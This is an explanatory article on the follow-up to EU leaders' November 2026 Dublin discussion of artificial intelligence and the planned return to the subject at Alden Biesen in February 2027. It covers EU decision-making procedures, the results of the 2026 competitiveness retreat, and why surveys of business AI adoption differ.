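# The EU leaders' return to artificial intelligence in February 2027: the follow-up to the Dublin summit and the decisions expected

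## What EU leaders agreed in Dublin and how the follow-up works

On 13 November 2026 the leaders of the 27 European Union countries met in Dublin for their first discussion devoted to artificial intelligence. Afterwards António Costa, who chairs their meetings, announced that they would discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen, a castle in the east of Belgium.

Costa is President of the European Council, where the leaders and the president of the European Commission set the Union's direction but do not pass laws. The Commission, the EU's executive under Ursula von der Leyen, proposes laws and budgets, which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU then adopt. The Council of the EU is made up of national ministers and is separate from the European Council.

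In Dublin, the leaders discussed how much European businesses use AI, who will pay for computing centres, how far Europe relies on foreign suppliers, what safety rules it needs and how AI will affect jobs. They cannot pass laws or spend money on any of these by themselves, but they can tell the bodies that do have those powers what to work on. Much depends on how clearly and how soon they do so.

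### Costa's announcement

Costa appears to have announced the February return to AI himself, as none of the three news reports cited here mentions a joint decision by the 27 leaders. *AB yapay zekada teknolojik bağımsızlığın yolunu arıyor*, the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı's report of the Dublin press conference, says Costa added at the end of his remarks that AI would return at the leaders' summit on 5 February. *Roundup* (2026), from the Chinese state agency Xinhua, also attributes the plan to Costa but gives only the month. *EU Leaders Put Investment and AI Value Chains at Center* (2026), from the news site EconoTimes, reports Costa as saying that the European Council would return to AI at Alden Biesen.

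The place is therefore less well supported than the date, but it is plausible because Costa took the leaders to the same castle for a retreat in February 2026.

The distinction makes little legal difference, because the president of the European Council convenes its meetings and can put AI on the programme without a vote. It matters slightly more politically, since a government that would rather spend 5 February on Ukraine or trade can say so without breaking a promise. Costa can also change the day's programme without asking anyone to go back on an agreed text.

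Xinhua wrote that the leaders called for greater investment and stronger cooperation on AI, which is a fair account of the mood. But the Council's written summary, as EconoTimes reported it, describes a conversation rather than an agreement. It says the leaders "discussed" investment, infrastructure and access to clean, affordable energy, and "considered" AI's effects on jobs and society. Von der Leyen came closest to claiming an agreement when she told reporters, according to Anadolu Ajansı, that she saw a common will among the leaders to finance technological independence. That was her impression, and she may well be right, but it doesn't mean the leaders agree on who should pay.

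### The meeting on 13 November

Costa sent his letter on 3 November, ten days before the summit. The summary line of Costa (2026), *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026*, which the Council published, lists artificial intelligence as the only subject. That evening he wrote on X that the focus would be "how the EU can strengthen its competitiveness and AI sovereignty" and the EU's part in international cooperation on governing AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). Sovereignty here means being able to obtain and run key technology without depending on suppliers that another state could cut off.

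Costa said he called the leaders together because AI was developing so fast that they needed to discuss it at their own level. Cuomo (2026), in *Costa*, an article for the Italian news site Eunews, quoted two further passages from his letter. In one, Costa told the leaders that the EU must define its position in the global AI race. In the other, he asked them to discuss the opportunities AI offers and how it is transforming European economies and societies. The letter thus covered both industry and society, and the day was divided the same way.

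The leaders also received a steering note, a short paper that frames a discussion in advance. EconoTimes reported that, according to the note, providers outside Europe supply key inputs for AI: computing power, advanced models, semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and software. Also according to the note, European investors had yet to match some of the large, risky investments in the field, and investors from outside the EU often make them instead. The note referred to the EU's next long-term budget, which covers 2028 to 2034, and to the European Competitiveness Fund, which the Commission has proposed within that budget to support industry and technology.

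According to the note, the budget "could" play a decisive role, while Xinhua reported Costa as saying after the meeting that it "would". Both are reporters' paraphrases, so the firmer verb may be the reporter's rather than Costa's. If it is Costa's, it is about the only visible sign that the discussion changed anything.

Two guests joined the leaders. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral, attended the session on competitiveness, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI and who now warns about its dangers, attended the session on AI's effects on society (EconoTimes, *Costa Says EU Leaders Agreed on Ukraine Talks Team in Dublin*, 2026). Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026) describes the subject as how Europe can build an AI industry while making sure that companies develop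 the technology responsibly. The pairing is sensible, although Mistral would be an obvious beneficiary of public money for European computing power and models, while Hinton has no company to build.

Von der Leyen told the press afterwards that her priorities were rapid and widespread use of AI, stronger technological capacity and sovereignty, and clear rules that create trust. Costa made similar points but put more emphasis on rules and trust. Anadolu Ajansı reported him as saying that public confidence requires clear oversight of risks, and that no AI strategy can succeed without trust. He wanted the EU to use its experience of regulating AI in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. EconoTimes quoted him as saying that Europe could be a "leading and sovereign player" in important parts of the AI value chain, which covers everything an AI service needs, from energy and chips to computing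 centres, models and applications.

Ukraine was also on the agenda. Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, had asked for the leaders to discuss in Dublin who should represent Europe in peace talks with Russia, and Costa confirmed her request in a reply on 5 November, two days after his AI invitation. By the day of the summit, the European Council's page *Informal meeting of heads of state or government* (2026) gave its purpose as AI and support for Ukraine. Early that morning, Euronews' *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit* (2026) predicted that the dispute over the envoy would dominate. It is hard to tell from outside how the leaders divided their time, but the main news that afternoon was Costa's announcement of a European negotiating team made up of the EU institutions, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland.

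Costa said that the leaders had agreed on the Ukraine team, but the Council's summary, as EconoTimes noted, describes it as a proposal and adds that the team would help organise the EU's contribution in cooperation with all the member states. Since the two accounts differ on the most urgent question of the day, claims that "leaders agreed" on AI also deserve some suspicion, because nobody had put a specific AI decision in front of them.

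### From a discussion to a law or a budget

Dublin was an informal meeting. Informal meetings bring together the same people as a formal European Council, but they do not adopt conclusions, the written text in which a formal European Council tells the other EU institutions what to work on. The public mostly gets the president's account instead. When the leaders met informally on 22 January 2026 to discuss relations with the United States and the security of Greenland, the outcome appeared as *Oral conclusions drawn by President António Costa following the informal meeting* (2026), a first-person statement by the chair ("I want to be very clear").

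This format lets leaders speak candidly and test ideas without negotiating exact wording, but it gives the rest of the EU system no text to act on.

The next step is a formal meeting of the European Council. Under Article 15 of the Treaty on European Union, the European Council gives the Union "the necessary impetus for its development" and defines its general political directions and priorities, but it "shall not exercise legislative functions". The leaders meet formally at least twice every six months and decide by consensus except where the treaties provide otherwise. The article does not mention informal meetings.

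Consensus means that a text is adopted if no leader objects to it. Any one of the 27 can therefore block a sentence, which is usually softened until no one objects. When that doesn't work, the other leaders can issue the text in their own name, as 26 of them did in March 2025 after Hungary refused to support a text on Ukraine. Such a text still carries political weight, but it does not count as conclusions of the European Council.

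Conclusions typically invite the Commission to propose something, such as a law, a fund or a plan with dates. The Commission can legally decline, because its members may not take instructions from governments. But von der Leyen sits at the table while the leaders agree the text, so the invitations seldom surprise her. The Commission can also make a proposal without an invitation, even the week after an informal meeting, if it thinks governments are receptive.

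After the proposal the path depends on whether the leaders want a rule or money.

For an ordinary law, Parliament and the ministers in the Council of the EU each decide what changes they want to the proposal, then negotiate a common text. The ministers approve it by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A detailed AI law can therefore pass despite the objections of several governments, even if the leaders' general statement behind it needed the consent of all 27. The process is slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages after that.

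The ministers must adopt the long-term budget unanimously, so any government can veto it. For this reason, the leaders normally settle the main figures themselves, in conclusions, before the ministers act. Parliament must also give its consent, but it cannot amend the budget. The Competitiveness Fund needs its own law too, but how much it can spend depends on the budget. For the 2021–2027 budget, the Commission made its first proposal in May 2018, the leaders reached their deal in July 2020, and the ministers adopted the budget that December, two weeks before it began.

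The follow-up can move faster. In February 2025 the leaders spent a day on defence in the same informal style. By October, *Remarks by President António Costa at the doorstep* (Costa, 2025) listed what had followed: a Commission White Paper, a way for governments to exempt defence spending from the EU's fiscal rules, and SAFE, a loan programme for buying arms. SAFE went from that first discussion to adoption in less than four months because the ministers adopted it alone, under an emergency clause that leaves Parliament out. Parliament later took them to court. It is very doubtful that AI computing centres could qualify as an emergency.

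The follow-up worked less well in the autumn of 2025. After an informal meeting in Copenhagen at the start of October, Costa promised that the formal European Council on 23 October would be "decision time". "And we delivered," Costa (2025) said that day in *Remarks by President António Costa at the press conference*. On Ukraine's finances, the leaders committed to meeting the country's needs but did not settle how to raise the money until December.

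The closest precedent is the 2026 retreat at Alden Biesen, which Costa said "paved the way" for concrete actions in March (*Remarks by President António Costa at the press conference*, 2026). The formal European Council of 19 March then endorsed an action plan with deadlines, as Costa announced afterwards in *Remarks by President António Costa at the press conference* (2026). If he means to repeat this pattern with AI, the key text will be the one that follows 5 February.

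The Brussels Times' *EU faces crossroads on enlargement, AI, and economy, Costa warns* (2026) reported on 3 December a speech in which Costa said the European Council should concentrate on strategic priorities and the hardest political differences instead of trying to decide everything. He also said it should make sure that the EU institutions and member states act on its conclusions. For AI, that implies leaving the technical detail to others and settling the disputes that ministers cannot, the largest of which is the budget.

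### Preparing for Alden Biesen

Under Article 15, the president prepares the European Council's work with the president of the Commission, based on work by the General Affairs Council, where the ministers for European affairs meet. For a formal meeting, Costa sends those ministers an annotated draft agenda at least four weeks ahead, then draft conclusions, and national ambassadors in Brussels negotiate the wording. An informal meeting needs only an invitation, and perhaps a steering note and a guest or two.

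Ireland holds the six-month presidency of the Council of the EU, and so chairs the meetings of ministers, until 31 December 2026. Lithuania takes over on 1 January 2027, before the leaders return to AI in February, and Greece follows in July. The three countries share a programme that runs to the end of 2027. Ireland made AI a theme of its term and scheduled a conference in Dublin on 14 October to open a European AI Innovation Month, which was to end in Brussels on 17 November (Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union, *International AI Summit*). The Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, hosted the leaders' meeting during the Innovation Month.

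Costa will chair the leaders' meeting at Alden Biesen on 5 February, as he would whichever country held the presidency. Lithuania's influence as presidency will come through its ministers and diplomats, who will chair most of the negotiations on EU laws during the first half of 2027. They can give a file more or less meeting time, and they draft the compromises. If the leaders want quick action on AI, Lithuanian officials will be largely responsible for finding the time for it.

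As of 6 December, there is no sign of a published agenda for February or of a change to the date or place. In his December speech, Costa mentioned the Dublin discussion and repeated that AI's effects on work would be a central theme of the 2027 Social Summit, but The Brussels Times' report includes no remarks from him about Alden Biesen. It is too early to read much into this, because he invited the leaders to Dublin ten days before they met. The same interval would put the next letter at about 26 January.

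The 5 February meeting will probably be informal, like the 2026 retreat, because it is planned for a castle in the Belgian countryside. Under the European Council's rules, formal meetings take place in Brussels unless there are exceptional circumstances and the member states' ministers or ambassadors unanimously agree to move them. If the February meeting is informal, it will produce no conclusions either, and the earliest formal text on AI to result from it would come from the next European Council. It is less certain how much of the day will go to AI, since the invitation to Dublin also began with a single subject.

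### Calendar

The dates run from Costa's invitation to the spring European Council. Those after 6 December are plans or expectations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 November 2026 | Costa invites the leaders to Dublin to discuss AI |
| 5 November | Costa confirms Meloni's request to discuss Europe's representative in the Ukraine talks |
| 12 November | Leaders from across Europe, including non-EU countries, hold the European Political Community summit in Dublin |
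| 13 November | Informal meeting of the 27 on AI and Ukraine; Costa announces the return to AI in February |
| 26–27 November | Date of the next European Council, with Ukraine's financing for 2027 on the agenda, as Xinhua reported beforehand |
| About 27 November | End of the two weeks within which von der Leyen promised first results of the Commission's work on AI in selected sectors |
| 2 December | Date that Emmanuel Macron, the French president, gave for a meeting of European technology leaders in Paris, with the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, as co-host |
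| 1 January 2027 | Lithuania takes over the presidency of the Council of the EU from Ireland |
| About 26 January | Costa's invitation to Alden Biesen, if he keeps to the interval he used for Dublin |
| 5 February | Leaders return to AI at Alden Biesen |
| March (expected) | First formal European Council after Alden Biesen, and the first chance for conclusions that build on it |

The March date is inferred from the usual timing of the spring European Council, which also met in March in 2026. Under the four-week rule for draft agendas, Costa's paper for a mid- or late-March meeting would be due in the second half of February, just after Alden Biesen. That leaves some time, but not much, to turn a discussion into draft conclusions.

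The date of one entry is uncertain. Von der Leyen promised an ambitious financing proposal for "the next meeting", which literally meant the European Council in late November but could also mean the next meeting on AI, on 5 February. Neither Xinhua nor Anadolu Ajansı reports her saying which she meant.

On 30 November the EU's envoy for industrial AI warned that Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Such a round number is partly a way to get attention, but taken literally it puts the deadline between the end of November 2027 and the end of May 2028. The EU's next long-term budget starts within that period, on 1 January 2028. A new AI law proposed in March 2027 would not enter into force until the summer of 2030 if it moved at the pace of the AI Act.

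## The February 2026 retreat at Alden Biesen and what came of it

EU leaders met at Alden Biesen on 12 February 2026 to discuss the economy. Deadlines followed within five weeks, and several proposed laws soon after. Ten months after the meeting, few of those proposals have become law.

Costa sent the invitation on 2 February, ten days before the retreat, and later gave the same notice for Dublin. In *Informal EU leaders' retreat of 12 February 2026*, Costa (2026) proposed a day on strengthening the single market, which lets goods, services, money and people move between EU countries. He invited Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, former Italian prime ministers who had each written an influential report on the European economy. The day was to start at 10.30 with Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament. Draghi would then speak about competition from outside Europe, and Letta would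 speak about the single market after lunch. In the last session, the 27 leaders would discuss which tools to use.

Before the retreat, Costa also wrote that he intended to reflect the discussions in the preparation and outcome of the formal European Council in March. His letter for February 2027 may show whether he plans a similar follow-up.

Nineteen leaders had asked for the discussion in October 2025, according to *Outcome of the 12 February 2026 EU leaders' competitiveness retreat*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Papunen and Worum, 2026). Germany, Italy and Belgium gathered 19 governments for a meeting just before the retreat, and six northern countries also published a joint paper beforehand. The leaders adopted no conclusions, but the briefing lists seven points of consensus, including simpler rules, cheaper energy, a preference for European suppliers in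 strategic sectors and better use of Europeans' savings.

AI was a minor subject that day. Costa said afterwards that leaders had mentioned it among the sectors worth protecting, alongside defence, space and quantum technology.

### Three requests and their progress

The leaders supported a "28th regime", an optional set of company rules that a start-up could use across the EU instead of choosing among 27 national ones. The Commission proposed it on 18 March under the name EU Inc. The next day, in its formal conclusions, the European Council (2026) called on Parliament and the ministers to agree the law by the end of 2026. The ministers adopted their negotiating position on 23 October, 31 weeks after the proposal, as the Council of the EU's *EU Inc* (2026) records. That is quick by EU standards, as they needed about 85 weeks to reach the same stage on the AI Act. The October position left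 just under ten weeks for a deal with Parliament, and there is no sign of one as of 6 December.

Work on a preference for European suppliers has gone less well. Before the retreat, France wanted a "buy European" clause, nine governments were reluctant, and Germany and Italy favoured a looser "Made with Europe". At the retreat, the leaders settled on a preference for selected strategic sectors, which they would define after further analysis. On 4 March the Commission proposed the Industrial Accelerator Act, which would attach conditions on origin, carbon emissions or both to public contracts and subsidies for goods such as cars, steel and cement. Two weeks later, the leaders asked for agreement on the act by the end of 2026.

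On 3 December, about nine months after the "Made in Europe" rules were proposed, industry ministers were still debating them, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026). They disagree about which trading partners' goods should count under the rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU split over partners in 'Made in Europe' rules* describes a draft by Ireland, which chairs the talks. The draft would admit electric vehicles from partners such as Britain and components from Japan and South Korea. France opposes including the Japanese and South Korean components, Spain also wants a short list of partners, and other countries want to recognise the EU's free trade agreements more broadly.

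Euronews' *What counts as ‘Made in Europe’?* (2026) reported a split between France, Germany and Spain in September. This is recognisably the argument that the retreat had supposedly settled. The leaders had agreed on the words "targeted" and "proportionate" but left the list of countries for later. Ireland hopes the ministers will reach a common position on 9 December. But Parliament is still reviewing the proposal and would then have to negotiate with them, so the year-end deadline will almost certainly be missed.

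The leaders were most specific about capital markets. They agreed on a June 2026 deadline for finishing the first phase of the "savings and investment union", a group of laws intended to steer savings into European companies. If progress was too slow, they would consider enhanced cooperation, a procedure that lets nine or more countries go ahead without the rest. DW (2026) reported that Macron had hinted that France and Germany were moving closer on the subject.

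Five weeks later, the formal conclusions moved the date to the end of 2026. In mid-October the laws were still waiting for final adoption, although the Commission had proposed all of them before the retreat, the oldest in June 2025. One known difficulty is that some countries dislike the idea of central EU supervision of financial markets. Papunen and Worum say Ireland has reservations, although its prime minister, Micheál Martin, supported the faster timetable. Ireland has chaired the ministers' meetings since July, which put it in an awkward position, but that doesn't show that it slowed the laws down.

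### Requests that met their deadlines

In March the leaders also asked for an "ambitious AI omnibus by July 2026". In the EU, an omnibus is a law that amends existing laws to simplify them, and this one amended the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, 12 weeks before the retreat, and Parliament and the ministers adopted it on 29 June, less than 15 weeks after the leaders' request.

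Work on electricity grids went nearly as well. The leaders wanted a law by the end of 2026 to speed up construction, and negotiators reached a provisional deal on faster permits on 18 November, 35 weeks later (EUbusiness' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on grid package* (2026)). They had reached a second deal, on planning cross-border energy networks, by 3 December (EUbusiness' *EU agrees deal on new EU energy infrastructure rules* (2026)). The Commission had proposed the grids package in December 2025, so it too was under way before the leaders met.

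Outside pressure probably mattered more than an early start, which the capital markets laws had also had. Without the omnibus, many AI Act duties would have begun to apply in August, whether or not companies and regulators were ready. On energy, war in the Middle East had pushed up fuel prices by the time the leaders met in March. There was no comparable deadline or shock in the supervision of stock exchanges.

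In the conclusions, the leaders also invited the Commission to present a "technological sovereignty package", without giving a date. The Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act 11 weeks later, on 3 June, and in mid-October it was still before Parliament and the ministers.

### The single-market roadmap

At the retreat, von der Leyen promised the leaders a plan with measurable targets and deadlines. In March they launched it as the "One Europe, One Market" agenda, to be carried out in 2026 where possible and otherwise by the end of 2027. Reuters (2026) reported that the leaders had never before set deadlines for a series of single-market measures.

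The presidents of Parliament, the Council of the EU and the Commission signed a joint roadmap in Cyprus on 24 April, ten weeks after the retreat and five after the conclusions. The roadmap was supposed to carry out the leaders' wishes. The Commission's first version, of 17 April, mentioned enhanced cooperation as a possible way forward, which leaders had threatened in February to use for capital markets. The signed version dropped that reference and made some of the timetables vaguer, according to Agence Europe's *Commission, European Parliament and EU Council to sign roadmap for single market*. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, classes the roadmap as non-binding.

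Its main dates, together with those in the March conclusions, are these:

| Deadline | What the leaders or institutions wanted |
|---|---|
| June 2026 | Agreement on an electronic declaration for companies that send workers to another EU country |
| July 2026 | Agreement on the AI omnibus; a Commission review of the EU's carbon market |
| End of 2026 | Agreement on EU Inc., the Industrial Accelerator Act, the capital markets laws, the grids package and the remaining simplification laws then pending |
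| End of 2026 | A Commission map of Europe's dependencies in strategic sectors |
| March 2027 | "Concrete and tangible progress" in removing barriers within the single market |
| End of 2027 | Agreement on everything in the roadmap |

More than a third of the measures were due by the end of 2026, according to European Movement Ireland's *Just the Facts* (2026). The three institutions review progress every quarter. The Council of the EU published the second review, of 15 October, as *Steady progress on the 'One Europe, One Market' Roadmap* (2026).

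"Steady" is a generous word for it. The European Commission's *One Europe, One Market roadmap*, a public tracking page, showed the position on 14 October. Under simplification it listed ten full or partial adoptions, but six of them dated from before the retreat, one from as early as April 2025. Under digital technology and AI, it listed six proposals and no adoptions. The electronic declaration, due in June, was still waiting for final adoption, although the Commission had proposed it in November 2024. (The leaders had asked only for agreement by June, which can come some time before formal adoption.)

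The Commission caused some of the delay itself. It had planned to propose a Quantum Act by the end of June but had not done so by mid-October. It proposed a law on public procurement, planned for the same quarter, on 9 September.

Deadlines can also move without much notice. On 11 August the European Commission's *One Europe, One Market roadmap* gave the end of 2026 as the target for a tax simplification package. By October the target had moved to the last quarter of 2027, possibly because tax laws need the agreement of every government.

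On 4 November, the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) asked Parliament and the ministers to agree the roadmap's laws quickly, much as the leaders had in March.

### Judgements of the retreat

The participants were pleased with the retreat. Finnish prime minister Petteri Orpo called the discussion extremely valuable and said that the March meeting had to produce a clear plan, according to Finland Abroad's *EU leaders' retreat*. Nikos Christodoulides, the president of Cyprus, thought it one of the most important meetings the leaders had held. Macron was more guarded and gave the other leaders until the June European Council to agree on a package, according to Liboreiro, Corlin and colleagues (2026). The trade newsletter Agence Europe headlined its report *Meeting in Alden Biesen, EU27 more or less agree*.

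The best argument for the retreat is that the leaders followed up on it in March. They did so despite predictions that they would sideline it, as Drachenberg, Papunen and Worum (2026) point out in *Outcome of the meetings of EU leaders, 19 March 2026*. By then the war in the Middle East and its effect on energy costs overshadowed the economic debate, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 want to accelerate competitiveness reforms and have set deadlines* (2026). The trade union confederation CESI, which had reservations about the content, also saw a concrete move towards a more operational agenda (*One Europe, One Market, many questions*, 2026).

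The retreat deserves less credit for the proposals themselves. The Commission had planned the Industrial Accelerator Act for 26 February, after several delays, and already expected to present EU Inc. on 18 March, so both would probably have appeared in the spring anyway. The retreat added a date by which Parliament and the ministers should finish work on them.

Four days after the retreat, the economists Marco Buti and Marcello Messori argued in *A halved European Council* (2026) that the leaders had avoided the main question, which was how to pay for things that Europe needs in common. They returned to the argument after the Cyprus meeting in *Europe’s Leaders Risk Policy Paralysis in a Fractured World* (2026), writing that leaders kept endorsing ambitious goals without the means to reach them. Christel Delberghe, who heads the retail lobby EuroCommerce, made the narrower complaint that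 the roadmap lacked real commitment to measurable results, EUbusiness reported.

The record supports Buti and Messori. Draghi had estimated in September 2025 that Europe needed nearly €1.2 trillion of additional investment a year. France proposed joint borrowing to pay for some of it, but Germany refused. Costa limited the discussion at the retreat to private investment because the leaders were due to discuss the EU budget later in the year. The March conclusions on competitiveness did not settle who would provide the public money.

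### The timetable for 2027

If the follow-up to 5 February 2027 keeps the pace of 2026, it will run roughly as follows.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Time from the retreat | Equivalent in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa's invitation | 2 February | 10 days before | 26 January |
| Commission proposes a law it has already drafted | 4 March | 3 weeks | Late February |
| Formal conclusions with deadlines | 19 March | 5 weeks | Mid-March |
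| The three institutions sign a roadmap | 24 April | 10 weeks | Mid-April |
| Commission proposes an AI law after the leaders' request | 3 June | 16 weeks | Late May |
| Ministers adopt their position on a new law (EU Inc.) | 23 October | 36 weeks | Mid-October |

If a new AI law followed this pattern, it would still be under negotiation at the end of November 2027. The leaders will also have other business in March, the deadline they set for progress on single-market barriers.

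AI may differ from the economic requests the leaders made in March 2026, because so much of the discussion in Dublin concerned public money. The leaders could set deadlines for most of the March requests partly because those requests left out the long-term budget. Governments can be outvoted on most of the resulting laws, so a deadline puts some pressure on those that object. Each government has a veto over the budget, however, so one that dislikes the figures can let the deadline pass.

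## Business use of AI: the 37% figure and the plan to raise it

In Dublin, von der Leyen told reporters that on average 37% of EU businesses use AI, according to Anadolu Ajansı. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, puts the share at 20%. Both figures date from 2025 and are sound, but they measure different things. Judging how far Europe has to go, or whether a plan has worked, requires using the same measure throughout.

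The Commission has the start of a plan. On 30 November, its envoy for industrial AI delivered a blueprint for bringing AI into hospitals, factories and farms, but much of what he proposes would not change either figure.

### The survey behind the 37%

Von der Leyen gave no source in the remarks that Anadolu Ajansı reported, but the number almost certainly comes from the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending bank, which surveys companies every year. EIB (2025) found that 37% of EU firms used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code. The other large surveys of European firms give quite different averages, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the bank is her source, either she or the reporter dropped the word "generative". In the EIB survey, Finland had the highest share at 66%, followed by Denmark at 58% and the Netherlands at 55%, while Greece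 had the lowest at 19%.

The polling company Ipsos did the interviews by telephone between April and July 2025. It reached 11,990 firms in the EU, about 400 in each country, and another 801 in the United States. All had at least five employees and none were in finance, according to Ipsos' *EIB Investment Survey 2025*.

Interviewers asked companies by phone about their "systematic use of generative AI tools to improve processes" and gave ChatGPT, Bard and Copilot as examples. They then asked whether the company invests in such tools in areas like marketing, customer service or product development. On a strict reading, a firm where a few employees consult a free chatbot should answer no, but it is hard to know how many respondents read the question that way.

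The bank then weighted the answers by value added, which is the value of what a firm produces minus what it buys from others. A large car maker therefore counts for far more than a bakery. So the 37% means, roughly, that the companies using generative AI produce 37% of the value added, not that 37 out of every 100 companies use it.

The US share was 36%, and this near-tie is the most reassuring result for Europe. Either side could still be a few points ahead, because the bank gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for the EU and 5.3 points for the United States for a share of around 30%.

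American firms that use AI also tend to use it in more areas of the business. In the United States, 81% of them apply it in at least two areas, against 55% in the EU. Multiplying these figures by the overall shares of firms using AI gives about 29% of all firms in the United States and 20% in the EU, so Europe is well behind on this stricter measure. The widest gap is in human resources, where 48% of American firms that use AI apply it, against 19% of European ones. The sample included only 213 American firms that used AI, so the detailed figures are rough, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 26-point gap between 81% and 55%.

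### Why Eurostat's figure is lower

Eurostat found that 20% of EU enterprises with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024 and 7.7% in 2021, as The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) reported. Denmark led with 42%, ahead of Finland with 37.8%.

Eurostat's figure is 17 points lower than the bank's, even though several differences between the surveys ought to make it higher. Eurostat asks about a longer list of technologies, including image recognition and software that automates workflows as well as generative tools. The most common use is analysing written language, at 11.8% of firms, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Eurostat also leaves out firms with five to nine employees, which probably use AI less, and includes law firms and consultancies, which the bank leaves out.

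Much of the explanation is that Eurostat counts every enterprise once, whatever its size. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 100 firms. Ninety are small, and 15% of them use AI. Ten are large, and 60% of them use it. That makes 13.5 small users and 6 large ones, so 19.5% of the firms use AI. Now suppose the large firms produce 60% of the output and the small ones 40%. Weighted by output, the share is:

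0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 60% = 42%

The same firms use the same AI in both calculations.

In the real data the effect is smaller, because large and small firms are closer together in their use of AI. The bank found generative AI in 44% of firms with 250 or more employees and in 28% of smaller ones. For the average to be 37%, large firms must make up about 56% of the weight (9 of the 16 points between the two figures). Since large firms are a tiny minority of all companies, counting each firm once would have given a figure close to 28%, and probably lower, because the bank also weights by output among the smaller firms. Weighting therefore accounts for about nine of the 17 points, and perhaps more.

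The rest of the gap between the two surveys is harder to explain. More people may say yes to an interviewer who mentions ChatGPT than to a questionnaire that lists technologies by function. The gap also varies widely by country, which suggests that weighting is not the only cause. The Italian figure below comes from *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a summary of Eurostat's data by the Italian telecoms company TIM.

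| Country | Bank's survey, 2025 | Eurostat, 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 66% | 37.8% | 1.7 |
| Denmark | 58% | 42.0% | 1.4 |
| Sweden | 47% | 35.0% | 1.3 |
| Italy | 20% | 16.4% | 1.2 |
| Bulgaria | 22% | 8.5% | 2.6 |
| Poland | 26% | 8.4% | 3.1 |
| Romania | 30% | 5.2% | 5.8 |
| EU | 37% | 20.0% | 1.9 |

In Italy the two surveys nearly agree, while in Romania the bank's figure is almost six times Eurostat's. Weighting alone could explain that gap only if large Romanian firms were extraordinarily far ahead of small ones. Romania ranks above Italy in the bank's survey but at the bottom of the EU in Eurostat's, so governments should look at both to see where they stand.

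The disagreement over first place matters less. Both surveys put Finland and Denmark at the top, and the bank's survey had only about 400 interviews per country, so a national figure could easily be off by eight points, the size of Finland's lead over Denmark.

The Commission has used both sets of numbers. Its Apply AI strategy of October 2025 opens with Eurostat's figures for 2024, 13.5% of all businesses and 12.6% of small and medium-sized ones (European Commission). Thirteen months later its president said 37%. On Eurostat's own measure, business use rose from 13.5% to 20%, which is fast, but well short of the near tripling in about a year that comparing 13.5% with 37% would suggest.

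### More recent figures and the 2030 target

By the time von der Leyen spoke in Dublin, the bank's interviews were at least 15 months old. Actual use is almost certainly higher now. The bank planned its next round for March to June 2026 (EIB, 2026), but there is no sign of the results as of 6 December. Eurostat's June 2026 report on AI still uses 2025 data. Eurostat released those data in the second week of December last year, so if it keeps to that timetable, the leaders will have newer figures well before they meet at Alden Biesen.

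In an autumn 2026 Eurobarometer poll for the Commission, 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies said they used AI and algorithmic management, and another 21% planned to (EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026)). Algorithmic management is software that helps managers allocate tasks, draw up schedules or judge performance, and it does not have to involve AI. The 42% is therefore not directly comparable with the 37% average for 2025, and does not show that smaller firms have overtaken it.

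In the Digital Decade programme of 2022, Parliament and the ministers set a formal target for at least 75% of EU enterprises to use one or more of cloud computing, big data and AI by 2030. On a literal reading, a firm that rents online storage counts towards the target even if it uses no AI. However, the Commission's progress reports also compare AI use alone with the 75% target.

On that stricter reading, Eurostat's figure would have to rise by 11 percentage points a year from 2025. It rose by 6.5 points in the latest year, and at that pace it would reach only about 53% by 2030. But Denmark's figure rose by 14.5 points in one year, and forecasts in this area have proved unreliable. In 2024 the Commission projected that, on existing trends, only 17% of firms would use AI by 2030. Eurostat's figure passed that level the following year.

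The 75% target is a share of enterprises, while the bank's 37% is closer to a share of output, so the two should not be compared. Comparing them would make the EU look almost halfway to the target when, by the target's measure, it is just over a quarter of the way.

### Whether using AI makes firms more productive

Raising the rate of use is worthwhile only if firms benefit from it. The evidence that they do is encouraging so far but not very strong.

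*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a working paper for the chambers of commerce association Eurochambres, found that higher AI adoption went with higher labour productivity in European countries between 2021 and 2025. The link was strongest for image recognition and process automation, and among business functions it was most visible in marketing and sales. Small and medium-sized firms lagged behind large ones in every country.

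Colajanni used a fixed-effects regression, which removes differences that stay the same over the years. For example, Denmark is richer than Bulgaria every year, so that difference alone cannot produce the result. But the method doesn't show whether AI made firms more productive. Well-run firms with money to spare are more likely to buy AI, and many of them would have become more productive without it. Colajanni claims only a positive relationship, despite the word "effects" in the paper's title.

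The EIB attributes about 12% of the rise in EU firms' productivity since 2019 to AI. If productivity had risen by a hypothetical 5% over that period, AI would have contributed 0.6 percentage points. That would be a respectable contribution from a technology most firms had barely started to use, though nearly nine-tenths of the growth would have come from other causes.

Neither result provides much evidence about the tools behind the 37%. Older kinds of AI, such as image recognition on production lines, probably produced much of the measured gain, since businesses had hardly any generative AI to use in the first half of the period since 2019. Generative tools may turn out to be worth more, but these studies can't show it yet.

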